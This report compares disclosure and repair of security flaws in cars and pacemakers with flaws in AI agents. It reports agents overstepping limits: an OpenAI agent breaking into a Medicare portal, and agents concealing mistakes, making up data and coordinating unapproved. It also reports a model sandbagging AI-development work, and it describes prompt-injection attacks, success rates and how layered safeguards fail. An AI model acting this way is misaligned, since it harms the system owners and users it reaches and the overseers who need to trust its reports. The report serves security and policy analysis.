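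In the Cursor attack through Jira, the malicious text arrived in a ticket on a website run by Atlassian. A model that may have come from a third company followed it, and Cursor's software carried out the actions without asking the programmer, who had turned off approvals. Atlassian could reasonably say that its website only displays tickets. The model's maker could say that no model resists every injection, and Cursor could blame the programmer's settings. Each company could do something to help, but none would have to accept that the flaw was its own.

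Sometimes it is clearer who is responsible for a flaw. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another extension in the same browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension responded to a click without checking that a person had made it, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Anthropic is responsible for a missing check of this kind in its own extension, and an ordinary vulnerability report works well for it.

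In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms also differ widely in the information they require. For example, OpenAI's bounty form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS database has 53. Anyone who wants to warn several companies has to fill in several forms, and the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

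FLARE-AI is a single open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. For the Jira attack, it would work roughly like this:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Here the answers would be no, yes and no.
2. The form shows the questions that fit those answers. Six are compulsory, and a researcher with more to tell can fill in up to 30.
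3. The researcher names the affected system. Developers told Longpre's team that the model's name isn't enough, because Claude, for example, comes in many versions and also runs inside other companies' products, such as Cursor.
4. The software writes the report in a standard format that other programs can process, and suggests recipients. These can include developers, incident databases, and coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a flaw affects several companies.
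5. The researcher chooses who receives it, or downloads the report and sends it personally.

This would save a lot of typing and make it less likely that only one company hears about a flaw that affects five. It would do less to settle disputes about responsibility, because reports are routed based on the model the researcher names, and a small business that built its own support agent is unlikely to be on the list of recipients. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers, which may be the most common kind in agents. They also haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. So far, their evidence comes from security researchers who tried early versions on real flaws and said where they got stuck.

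The company that sells an agent to the user seems the best default for taking charge of flaw reports, much as GM had to answer for a modem it bought from Airbiquity. The seller decides which tools the agent can call and can usually restrict them without waiting for a better model. This default doesn't work for OpenClaw and similar software that users assemble themselves, because nobody sells the whole system.

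Each company that receives a report is also another place where it could leak. FLARE-AI keeps no copies on its own servers by default, which avoids creating one central store of unrepaired flaws, but the recipients still have their copies.

### How long a secret lasts

Miller and Valasek could publish part of their Jeep attack because they thought other skilled hackers would need months to work out the rest. AI tools are weakening that assumption, at least for software whose code is public.

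The best-known example comes from a post by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml, which Willison (2026) summarised in August. Developers of an OCaml project had shared a security fix publicly for comment, a step that normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have been using the attack "well before the public patch was available". When one model, Claude Fable, refused to help, he switched to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

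InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) brought a wider audience in October to the argument that open-source projects need to fix flaws and release the fixes faster. But the argument rests on one maintainer's account. The speed of the requests suggests that automated programs were watching public code, though nobody identified them, and a request that tries to exploit a flaw doesn't show that a break-in succeeded. Madhavapeddy also knows OCaml far better than most attackers, which may have helped him give his agents a useful hint.

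Google's findings in November are stronger evidence that this happens outside experiments. Google described an AI framework that turned published security patches into working attacks without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacks were real. They show that users have less time to install a fix after it is published. But the attacks began with patches that anyone could read, so they provide little evidence about whether a flaw can stay secret before its patch is published.

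A flaw can also stop being secret because someone else finds it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed to a case in which several groups using AI reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. If honest researchers found it several times, a criminal might have found it too. Bachmeyer advised refusing embargoes for flaws found with AI if secrecy slows the repair. Another participant, Stanley (2026), was tempted to treat every such flaw as trivially easy for others to find.

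How soon others find a flaw depends partly on how hard it is to find. Many people will probably find a flaw that a small model can find on a laptop in an hour, but others may not find one that took a leading company's best model and a large budget for months. The finder usually knows what the search required and could include that in the report, so that the recipient can judge how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

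Secrecy can also fail without AI. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux flaw whose fix was public but whose significance was supposed to stay secret for a few days. Someone noticed the change, worked out its significance and published it, ending the embargo early.

How much of this applies to agents depends on where they run. OpenClaw is open source, so its repairs are as visible as OCaml's and its users face the same race. A dot runs on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can change the software without showing anyone a patch. An embargo then causes little delay, and Bachmeyer's condition for refusing one usually isn't met. But a prompt injection is easier to work out from a hint than a mistake in a car's modem code. Announcing that an agent mishandles calendar invitations reveals most of the method, because the rest is ordinary writing. Researchers who want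 to name the product early, as Savage came to prefer, may have to leave out which kind of input is involved until the company has limited the damage.

The number of reports is a more ordinary threat to embargoes. The maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, said that his project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. The time GitHub took to assign CVE numbers for the project's security notices had grown from two or three days to three to four weeks. An embargo of a few days doesn't help much if the volunteer who has to read the report has dozens of others to review.

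### Telling people about damage already done

A flaw report describes damage that could happen, while an incident report describes damage that has happened. They need different contents and different recipients. The flaw report needs to reach someone who can repair the product. After a data leak, the people whose data leaked need to hear about it even if nobody yet knows the cause.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who include 23 experts from universities and industry, asked what an incident report should contain when an attacker has compromised an agent. They recommend much more detail than an ordinary log of errors:

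- the messages between the agent and its user, and the text of the model's reasoning;
- the outside material the agent read, with its source and version;
- what the agent wrote to its memory and read back from it;
- the tools it actually called, as well as those it could have called;
- the identity and permissions under which it made each call;
- how far it could act without a person's approval, both by design and in practice.

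The booking business shows why these details matter. Suppose paying customers receive cancellation notices. The agent may have left out the word "unpaid", or a malicious email may have told it to cancel everything. The damage looks the same, but read-only access would fix the first problem, while the second would require limiting what emails can trigger. If the company kept only a list of database commands, it couldn't tell which had happened. The evidence can also disappear, since an attacker can take down a web page once the agent has read it. An instruction planted in an agent's memory may do nothing for months, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months.

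Detailed logs are risky because they contain customers' private messages. An attacker might break into a company's agent partly to force the company to reveal confidential information in the report that follows. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant records, and they distinguish between what a company keeps as evidence and what it must publish.

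Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It has applied since August 2026, though amendments have postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty depends on harm, so it would not cover a hijacked Copilot agent that hurt nobody. The CVE catalogue would record the flaw, but the authorities might receive no report. This limit could be a sensible way to avoid flooding them, but it also means they won't learn from near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as an alternative, where a duty to report comes with a commitment not to punish the person who reports.

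### OpenAI's published cases

Agents also cause incidents without being attacked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue by an evaluation group, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 cases the agent both went beyond its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its records. That is mildly reassuring, although a catalogue can only include cases that left evidence.

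In early September 2026, outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. OpenAI explained that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, and that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such episodes, particularly when they don't look like traditional security incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

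On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehaviour under a new framework. During training or testing, agents had tried to conceal mistakes, made up data and acted without permission. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to escape oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

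Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

This is more openness than GM or Fiat Chrysler offered about their cars. But a company that chooses which cases to disclose can leave some out, and the wiki episode became public only because someone else found it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events and that a voluntary system has limits.

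### The Medicare breach

One of OpenAI's incidents had a government as its victim. The documents that Australia's government later tabled in parliament allow an unusually exact chronology, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

- **19 June 2026:** An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieves public and non-public data.
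- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of training and testing runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real.
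- **19 September:** By now, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or kept any access. The agent had been able to read parts of the server's internal files and settings, and had created a small test file.

As a flaw report, OpenAI's email was quite good. It went to the published address, explained what the weakness allowed, and offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI was also the intruder. Its email called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it like a tip from a stranger, starting with whether the flaw existed. A message telling senior officials that a company's agent had entered a government system would probably have been handled faster. Companies whose agents can reach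 other people's systems seem to need two procedures, one for reporting weaknesses they find and another for reporting their own break-ins.

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took up to 54 to notice the breach and another 29 to write. The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of such incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That duty would shorten the 29 days, but it would not shorten the 54 unless companies also had to watch their agents closely enough to know what happened. In the Jeep case, the company knew about the open port for 18 months before it told the regulator, so a notification deadline would have dealt with nearly all of the delay.

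Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he also described its direct effects as minor. He didn't directly answer a question about whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The official recommendations include a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

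### What protects the researcher

Outside researchers who test an agent for flaws mostly depend on the vendor's promise not to take legal action against them. This promise, called a safe harbour, typically protects people who follow the rules of a reporting policy. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Because many of the 264 companies they studied had no policy at all, at most about one in five offered a safe harbour.

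The US copyright exemptions that cover research on cars and medical devices don't fit hosted agents well. They deal with software locks on a product the researcher can take apart at home. Someone who tests a dot sends instructions to OpenAI's computers, so the company's permission matters much more.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who tests the Jira attack might have Cursor's permission but still use Atlassian's website and a third company's model in ways that neither has approved. The test can also affect people who never agreed to it, for example if the hijacked agent emails a real customer. Researchers can reduce this risk by using accounts and recipients they control, much as Curry and Shah tried their attack only on their own cars or on cars whose owners had consented.

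The rules are often vague. Among policies that mention legal compliance but not AI, about three quarters name no specific law and only require researchers to obey all applicable laws. One policy forbids anything that could harm the company's language models, without making clear whether a successful prompt injection counts as harm. A cautious researcher would have to ask the company first, and the company could refuse.

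A researcher who finds that a model produces sexual images of children could break the law by saving one as evidence for a report. FLARE-AI therefore stops such reports at the first step and directs the person to the right authorities. Few of the 12 systems that Longpre's team examined offered any guidance on this.

Only three of those 12 let the reporter remain anonymous. FLARE-AI lets people create a report without identifying themselves. This helps someone who fears a lawsuit, but the company then can't pay them a bounty or ask how to reproduce a flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting systems don't settle questions of liability, and call protection for good-faith researchers essential.

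## Repairing products already in use

Once a maker accepts that a reported flaw is real, it has to repair products that people already use. Makers of cars and implants could generally correct the faulty code, but the hard part was getting the correction to cars already sold and devices already implanted. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can update every customer's agent at once, but nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection.

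### Getting a fix to a car

GM first tried to protect its cars without changing them. In 2011 it worked with the mobile carrier Verizon to stop OnStar units from connecting to any servers except GM's own, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. The block failed, but Softpedia doesn't explain why.

GM completed the repair in early 2015 with a silent update, sent over the same mobile connection that the researchers had used to attack the car. Its executive Jeff Massimilla told Wired that the company had found a way to send updates to a system "not necessarily designed to do so", as emptywheel quotes him. Owners didn't have to do anything, and most of them presumably never knew. But an intruder who took over such a channel could also change the software in millions of cars, so the channel belongs in the threat model.

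Fiat Chrysler's repair depended on the owners. *Fiat Chrysler issues recall of 1.4 million vehicles over long-feared problem* (Kessler, 2015) reports that the company planned to mail each owner a USB drive with the update. Owners could also download the update onto their own drive or have a dealer install it. This process is slow, and it taught owners to plug in USB drives that arrived in the post, although Checkoway and colleagues had already listed USB drives among the ways an attacker could get into a car.

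Costa-Roberts (2015) pointed out in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car* that many cars could also stay vulnerable because their owners ignored the recall. According to Kessler, the regulator, NHTSA, wanted a formal recall partly because it would require the company to report regularly on how many cars it had repaired, which a service bulletin to dealers would not.

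The block on Sprint's network made up for much of this because it protected every car at once. On the day the company announced the recall, Valasek tried to reach his test Jeep again and found the route closed. The block was a mitigation that reduced the risk to each car until someone installed the update to fix the flaw in its radio.

GM's failed block and Sprint's successful one were similar, so a company can't tell from the plan alone whether such a block works. Someone has to repeat the attack once the block is in place, as Valasek did.

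### A pacemaker update that patients could refuse

In August 2017 Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, recalled some 465,000 pacemakers to install new software that addressed flaws MedSec had found. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) reports that patients kept their pacemakers but had to visit a clinic. A clinician installed the update with a programming device in about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a steady 67 beats per minute.

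The government advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), describes three flaws. An attacker near the patient could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending it commands. The attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio, because the device did not limit wake-up requests. Two of the older models sent patient information unencrypted. The update limited wake-up requests and the commands the pacemaker would accept by radio, and it stopped the unencrypted transmissions. An outside security firm checked that the update worked.

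The same advisory lists what could go wrong during the installation:

- the pacemaker could lose its settings or its diagnostic data;
- it could stay in backup mode;
- it could go back to the old software after an incomplete update;
- it could stop working altogether.

Based on its earlier updates, Abbott expected such update failures at rates well below 1%, but even a low rate could affect many of the 465,000 patients. For illustration, if one update in a thousand went wrong, 465 patients would have a problem, though probably a minor one for most, such as lost settings. Abbott and the FDA, meanwhile, knew of no attack on any of these devices, and an attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and near the patient.

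A patient could sensibly refuse Abbott's pacemaker update, especially one who depends on the device for nearly every heartbeat, because a failure would be an emergency. Abbott's medical advisory board suggested updating these patients in a place where staff could pace the heart temporarily and replace the device. The board also told doctors to consider the pacemaker's age and the patient's wishes. Someone whose device will soon need replacing may do better to wait, since every pacemaker Abbott made from 28 August 2017 came with the new software. A younger patient with a new device has more reason to accept the update, because refusing this one-time risk would leave the device open to attack for years.

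The board recommended having this conversation at the next regular appointment, so it did not think the matter was urgent enough for an earlier visit. In the same period, companies routinely told computer users to install security updates immediately. The difference is reasonable, since a laptop that fails during an update rarely hurts anyone.

### Products that can't take an update

Some products cannot be updated, either because they have no way to receive new software or because the company that would write it no longer exists. Their owners can replace them, stop using them, or change the environment they are used in.

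Sprint's block protected the Jeeps by changing their surroundings. It would have worked even if nobody could have updated the radios, because a distant attacker had to go through a network that Sprint controlled. This approach doesn't help with a pacemaker, because a nearby attacker transmits to it directly, so no phone company or anyone else can block the signal on the way.

Replacing a car radio is easy to recommend, but replacing an implant requires surgery. Abbott and the FDA advised against replacing pacemakers to fix the security flaws, even for patients with good reasons to refuse the update. For some patients, the best decision was therefore to keep a device with a known flaw. This is uncomfortable for security specialists, who tend to regard an unrepaired flaw as unfinished work, but I can't see what else a careful doctor could have told an elderly patient who depended on the pacemaker.

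### Hosted agents: fast delivery, incomplete fixes

Companies that host their own models don't have these delivery problems. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some work on developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that customers objected strongly and Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. A hosted model can also become unavailable to everyone, faster than any carmaker could take a car model off the road. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to Fable 5 and its sister model stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive.

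The hard part of repairing an agent is removing the flaw. The telematics unit in the GM car accepted messages longer than the surrounding code could handle, and adding a length check there stops every overlong message, including those nobody has thought of yet. Prompt injections share no such simple property to check for, because an agent has to act on some of the text it reads and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

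OpenAI's bounty policy says that model issues have no direct fix. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) calls preventing prompt injection one of the company's highest priorities and reports how often attacks succeed, which a carmaker would have no reason to do after fixing its modem.

In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, according to Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. As with cars, the known damage so far is small compared with what researchers have shown to be possible.

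### How often attacks still succeed

Developers now publish measured success rates for prompt injection, but they measure different things.

OpenAI distinguishes *direct* attacks, where the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from *indirect* ones, which reach the agent through a tool, like the malicious web pages and emails in the earlier examples. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that the results are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real break-in. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, this later model resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks.

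Anthropic's tests vary the setting and allow repeated tries. The technology site VentureBeat summarised Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the coding figure for Fable 5 from the June system card.

| Model, 2026 | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent operates a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
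| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0 of 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct attacks | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

The setting matters at least as much as the model. The same Claude model resisted every attack in a restricted coding task but often failed when it operated a screen. Even in the coding task, the true attack success rate may be above zero. If it were 1%, a tester would still see no successes in 200 independent tries about 13% of the time.

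The success rate of indirect attacks on OpenAI's models fell by about a quarter from August to October, assuming OpenAI used the same tests for both models. That's progress, but roughly one attack in 35 still worked.

An outside test makes it a little easier to compare companies. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would leak private data, destroy files, take over a system or move money. Its 1,804 attacks came from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose attacks that worked on many models.

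Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark, but the comparison with other companies' models isn't quite fair to either side. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection, while rival models may have had theirs on. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to do worse, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Some of the answers in Anthropic's tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering.

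A fixed set of attacks also mainly shows how a model handles known attacks. The security company PromptArmor generates new ones from real attack chains and tries them in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark had hijacked as far as the company knows. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding problems, but a successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability.

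### A hundred attempts at 1%

A low success rate protects much less well than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of succeeding, all *n* = 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 attempts.

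The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is only approximately true. For Opus 4.6, with a 17.8% success rate per try, it predicts that an attacker will reach 78.6% after about eight tries, but Anthropic's testers needed 200. This is probably because the tasks differ. Some can be hijacked within a few tries, but almost no attack works on others, so further tries on those achieve little.

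Suppose one agent set-up in a hundred obeys every malicious email and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who sends the same email a hundred times to one randomly chosen set-up also succeeds only 1% of the time. If each email instead had an independent 1% chance of working on any set-up, the attacker would succeed at least once 63% of the time. An average of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% over a hundred repeated attempts.

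Real attackers learn from failed attempts, which can raise their chance of success above 63%. But a company that notices dozens of failures can block the sender or change its filter. The sizes of both effects are unknown for agents in ordinary use.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, an example Anthropic gives. If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, he can expect about ten victims, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects how much that number varies. Many customers use the same model, so one email might hijack no agents or hundreds at once.

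### Updates that change something else

Pacemaker patients were warned that an update could erase their device's settings. Updates to an AI model can also have side effects, which are harder to list in advance.

Developers try to repair models by training them on known attacks. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of variations of the same one, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

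A new version can also get worse at something while its developer advertises an improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for playing this down beneath a reassuring headline. It found similar setbacks in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's and Simula's accounts can both be right if the setback was in settings that the benchmark doesn't cover. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 in each of its injection tests, so the problem may have been temporary.

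A customer who depends on an agent can't do much with this information before the next version arrives. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. A careful tester could easily spend those 69 days on one version.

The pacemaker patients could discuss the update with a doctor and refuse it, but people who use a consumer agent usually get the new model as part of the service. As its equivalent of a clinic visit, the booking business from the OpenClaw example could sensibly run a short set of its own tests after each change. It would test how the agent handles a malicious customer email, a request for somebody else's records, and the instruction to cancel only unpaid bookings, and repeat each test many times.

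### Downloaded models and agents on users' machines

How quickly a developer can repair a model depends on who hosts it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can release a better version but can't change or delete the copies.

When Fiat Chrysler recalled cars, it could look up the affected ones, write to their owners, and count the repairs. A developer of downloadable weights generally has no list of who runs them, and people may have altered their copies or built them into other products. The nearest equivalent to a recall is a public notice asking users to switch to a newer model. Even users who read it may keep the old model, because a different one could break something that works.

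Attackers can also practise in private on downloaded weights, as the car researchers did on the sedans they bought. An attacker can make a million attempts without anyone noticing, whereas the operator of a hosted agent can see them. An attack developed this way may also work on other models, since Gray Swan easily found attacks that succeeded against many models.

Defenders also have advantages. Honest researchers can examine the weights as closely as attackers can. A business can keep one version for as long as it likes and test it thoroughly, as with a car whose software stays the same, but any flaw in that version also remains.

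When an agent is installed on a user's own machine, the program that carries out its actions may be old even if the model is new. Anthropic's Claude Code runs its program on the programmer's computer and its model on servers, so Anthropic can improve the model for everybody, but fixing a mistake in the program requires a new local version. Like the Jeep owners with a USB stick, each OpenClaw user has to install the repair. Their position may be worse, because nobody knows how many are out of date.

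Updating an agent's software may not fully repair it either. If an attacker has already planted an instruction in the agent's memory or changed its settings, the new version can fix the vulnerability but leave those changes in place. Whoever repairs an installed agent should probably check its memory, permissions and extensions too.

### Repairing the limits around the model

The best argument that prompt injection can still be repaired, despite these difficulties, is that companies don't need to repair the model if they can repair the system around it. This would put into practice the proposal to treat the model as an untrusted part.

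If ordinary software enforces the rule that the booking agent may email only approved recipients, an email to a stranger fails every time, so an attacker can't improve the odds on that route by trying repeatedly. When someone finds a gap, a programmer can close it, repeat the exact request that got through, and keep that request as a test for every later version. After IBM's tests, for example, a developer could take the risky utilities off the list of permitted commands and check that the attack no longer worked.

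Putting a protection outside the model isn't enough, though. Anthropic surrounds its agents with one layer that flags text in tool results that looks like an injected instruction, and another that tries to block dangerous actions before they happen. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get through. But a malicious email that reads like an ordinary customer request could fool both, so the misses are probably related. Both layers also make judgements about language, so they make errors too. In the February tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 tries only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

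Fixed rules have weaknesses too. They cover only what somebody thought to write down, and they can't stop misuse of an action the agent needs, such as replying to a customer who turns out to be malicious. The business then has to write another rule.

These gaps resemble the flaws in cars more than prompt injection does, because a programmer can find the faulty rule and correct it. Delivering the correction is still a problem for agents on users' machines, where someone has to install the new rule. A business that runs a model from downloaded weights can add a rule itself without waiting for the publisher, which is easier than repairing the model. Like Sprint's block, the rule closes a route to the damage but leaves the original flaw in place. GM's block failed, which is why testers should attack again once the rule is in place.

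## What made car and device makers act

GM and Fiat Chrysler spent years repairing flaws that ordinary defences would have made much harder to exploit. Checkoway and colleagues listed several such defences in 2011. The car's phone unit could treat an incoming call only as a signal to wake up, then dial out to fetch instructions. Programmers could avoid functions long known to be unsafe and switch on standard protections that make coding mistakes harder to exploit. Makers could delete programs the car never needed, such as a text editor and a remote login service, which the researchers had used extensively in their attacks. The team pointed out that none of this was new, so it asked why carmakers hadn't done it already.

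### Why known defences went unused

Carmakers had never had to deal with attackers. Before cars had phone connections, the brake-line objection was correct, and engineers had no remote attackers to plan for. The team compared this to desktop computers in the early 1990s, when connecting them to the internet exposed existing weaknesses. Computer companies made security a priority only after high-profile attacks, and the team hoped carmakers would act sooner.

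Carmakers made things worse by buying finished units without their source code. They treated software like mechanical parts, and suppliers were reluctant to share the code because it was their main advantage over the carmakers. The team found units from different model years that did essentially the same job with completely different code, because different suppliers had written them. A defence that one supplier added could therefore disappear with the next contract unless the carmaker had specified it.

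These explanations come from one team's findings and its conversations with the industry, and they don't cover financial incentives. Buyers can't see whether a car's phone unit checks the length of a message, so a maker that pays for the check can't easily charge for it. Outside pressure can change this by making it expensive to neglect security.

### Publicity, share prices and lawsuits

Shortly after Wired published the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler said it would contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles and offer them an update, according to Krisher (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*. Within days, at the urging of regulators, it recalled about 1.4 million. Publicity alone seems to have produced only the smaller response, but it also drew in the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which opened an investigation and set out to learn which other carmakers used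 the same radio.

That week Mark Reuss, a GM executive, called security "one of the most important things we spend time on". But GM had been working on its own flaw since 2010, so his remark is poor evidence that the Jeep story changed anything at GM.

The share price put even less lasting pressure on St. Jude, because most of the fall after the MedSec report reversed before anyone fixed anything. An executive watching only the share price would have concluded that a security scandal passes in a few days, though a company without a takeover offer like Abbott's to support its shares might suffer for longer.

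Liability had a less visible effect in these cases. A person who sues a maker usually has to show harm, and criminals don't seem to have harmed anyone through the flaws in the Impala, the Jeep or the implants. The lawsuit that did affect events was one St. Jude filed against the people who had published flaws in its devices. Liability could become a much stronger pressure after a first attack with victims, but a maker that waits until then to act is doing what the computer industry did.

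### How a hackable radio became a recall

According to Jalopnik's *Fiat Chrysler Waited 18 Months To Tell Feds About Hacking Flaw*, a US carmaker has five days to tell NHTSA about a flaw that presents an unreasonable risk to public safety. If the open port on the Jeep's radio was such a flaw, Fiat Chrysler missed the deadline by about a year and a half. In its filings, the company treated the port as a software issue rather than a safety defect, so by its own reading the five days never began. It maintained that it had told the agency in a "reasonable and timely manner".

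The company had some basis for this position, since it had received no complaints or warranty claims and nothing had gone wrong on the road apart from the demonstration. Those checks make sense for a badly made brake hose, which fails in some cars before others. But a vulnerability causes no failures until somebody uses it, and then it could cause thousands in an afternoon. The absence of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that the Jeep was safe.

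NHTSA wanted a recall anyway, and the company agreed to one out of what it called "an abundance of caution". The company never accepted that the flaw was a defect, so no court had to decide whether it was. NHTSA said the recall set "an important precedent" for how it and the industry would respond to such vulnerabilities, but the recall set no legal precedent.

Fiat Chrysler was also in a bad position to argue. It already faced penalties for years of late recalls, and around the same time NHTSA fined it a record $105 million for other failures, such as misleading the agency and not alerting owners. A carmaker with a cleaner record might have refused the recall, and nobody knows whether NHTSA would have won.

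The precedent probably matters most inside a company that receives a report like the one Fiat Chrysler got in January 2014. Its lawyers can no longer assume that recall law doesn't cover a hackable radio, and the company could now be fined for notifying late, in addition to paying for the repair. But a recall starts only after somebody has found the flaw, when the cars are already on the road. Abbott's 2017 pacemaker recall also came after outsiders had published the problem.

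### Approval before sale

An approval rule requires a maker to show what it did about security before it can sell the product. Fu noted in his 2025 talk that the United States has written security into statute for medical devices but not for vehicles. The main approval rule for cars comes from the United Nations.

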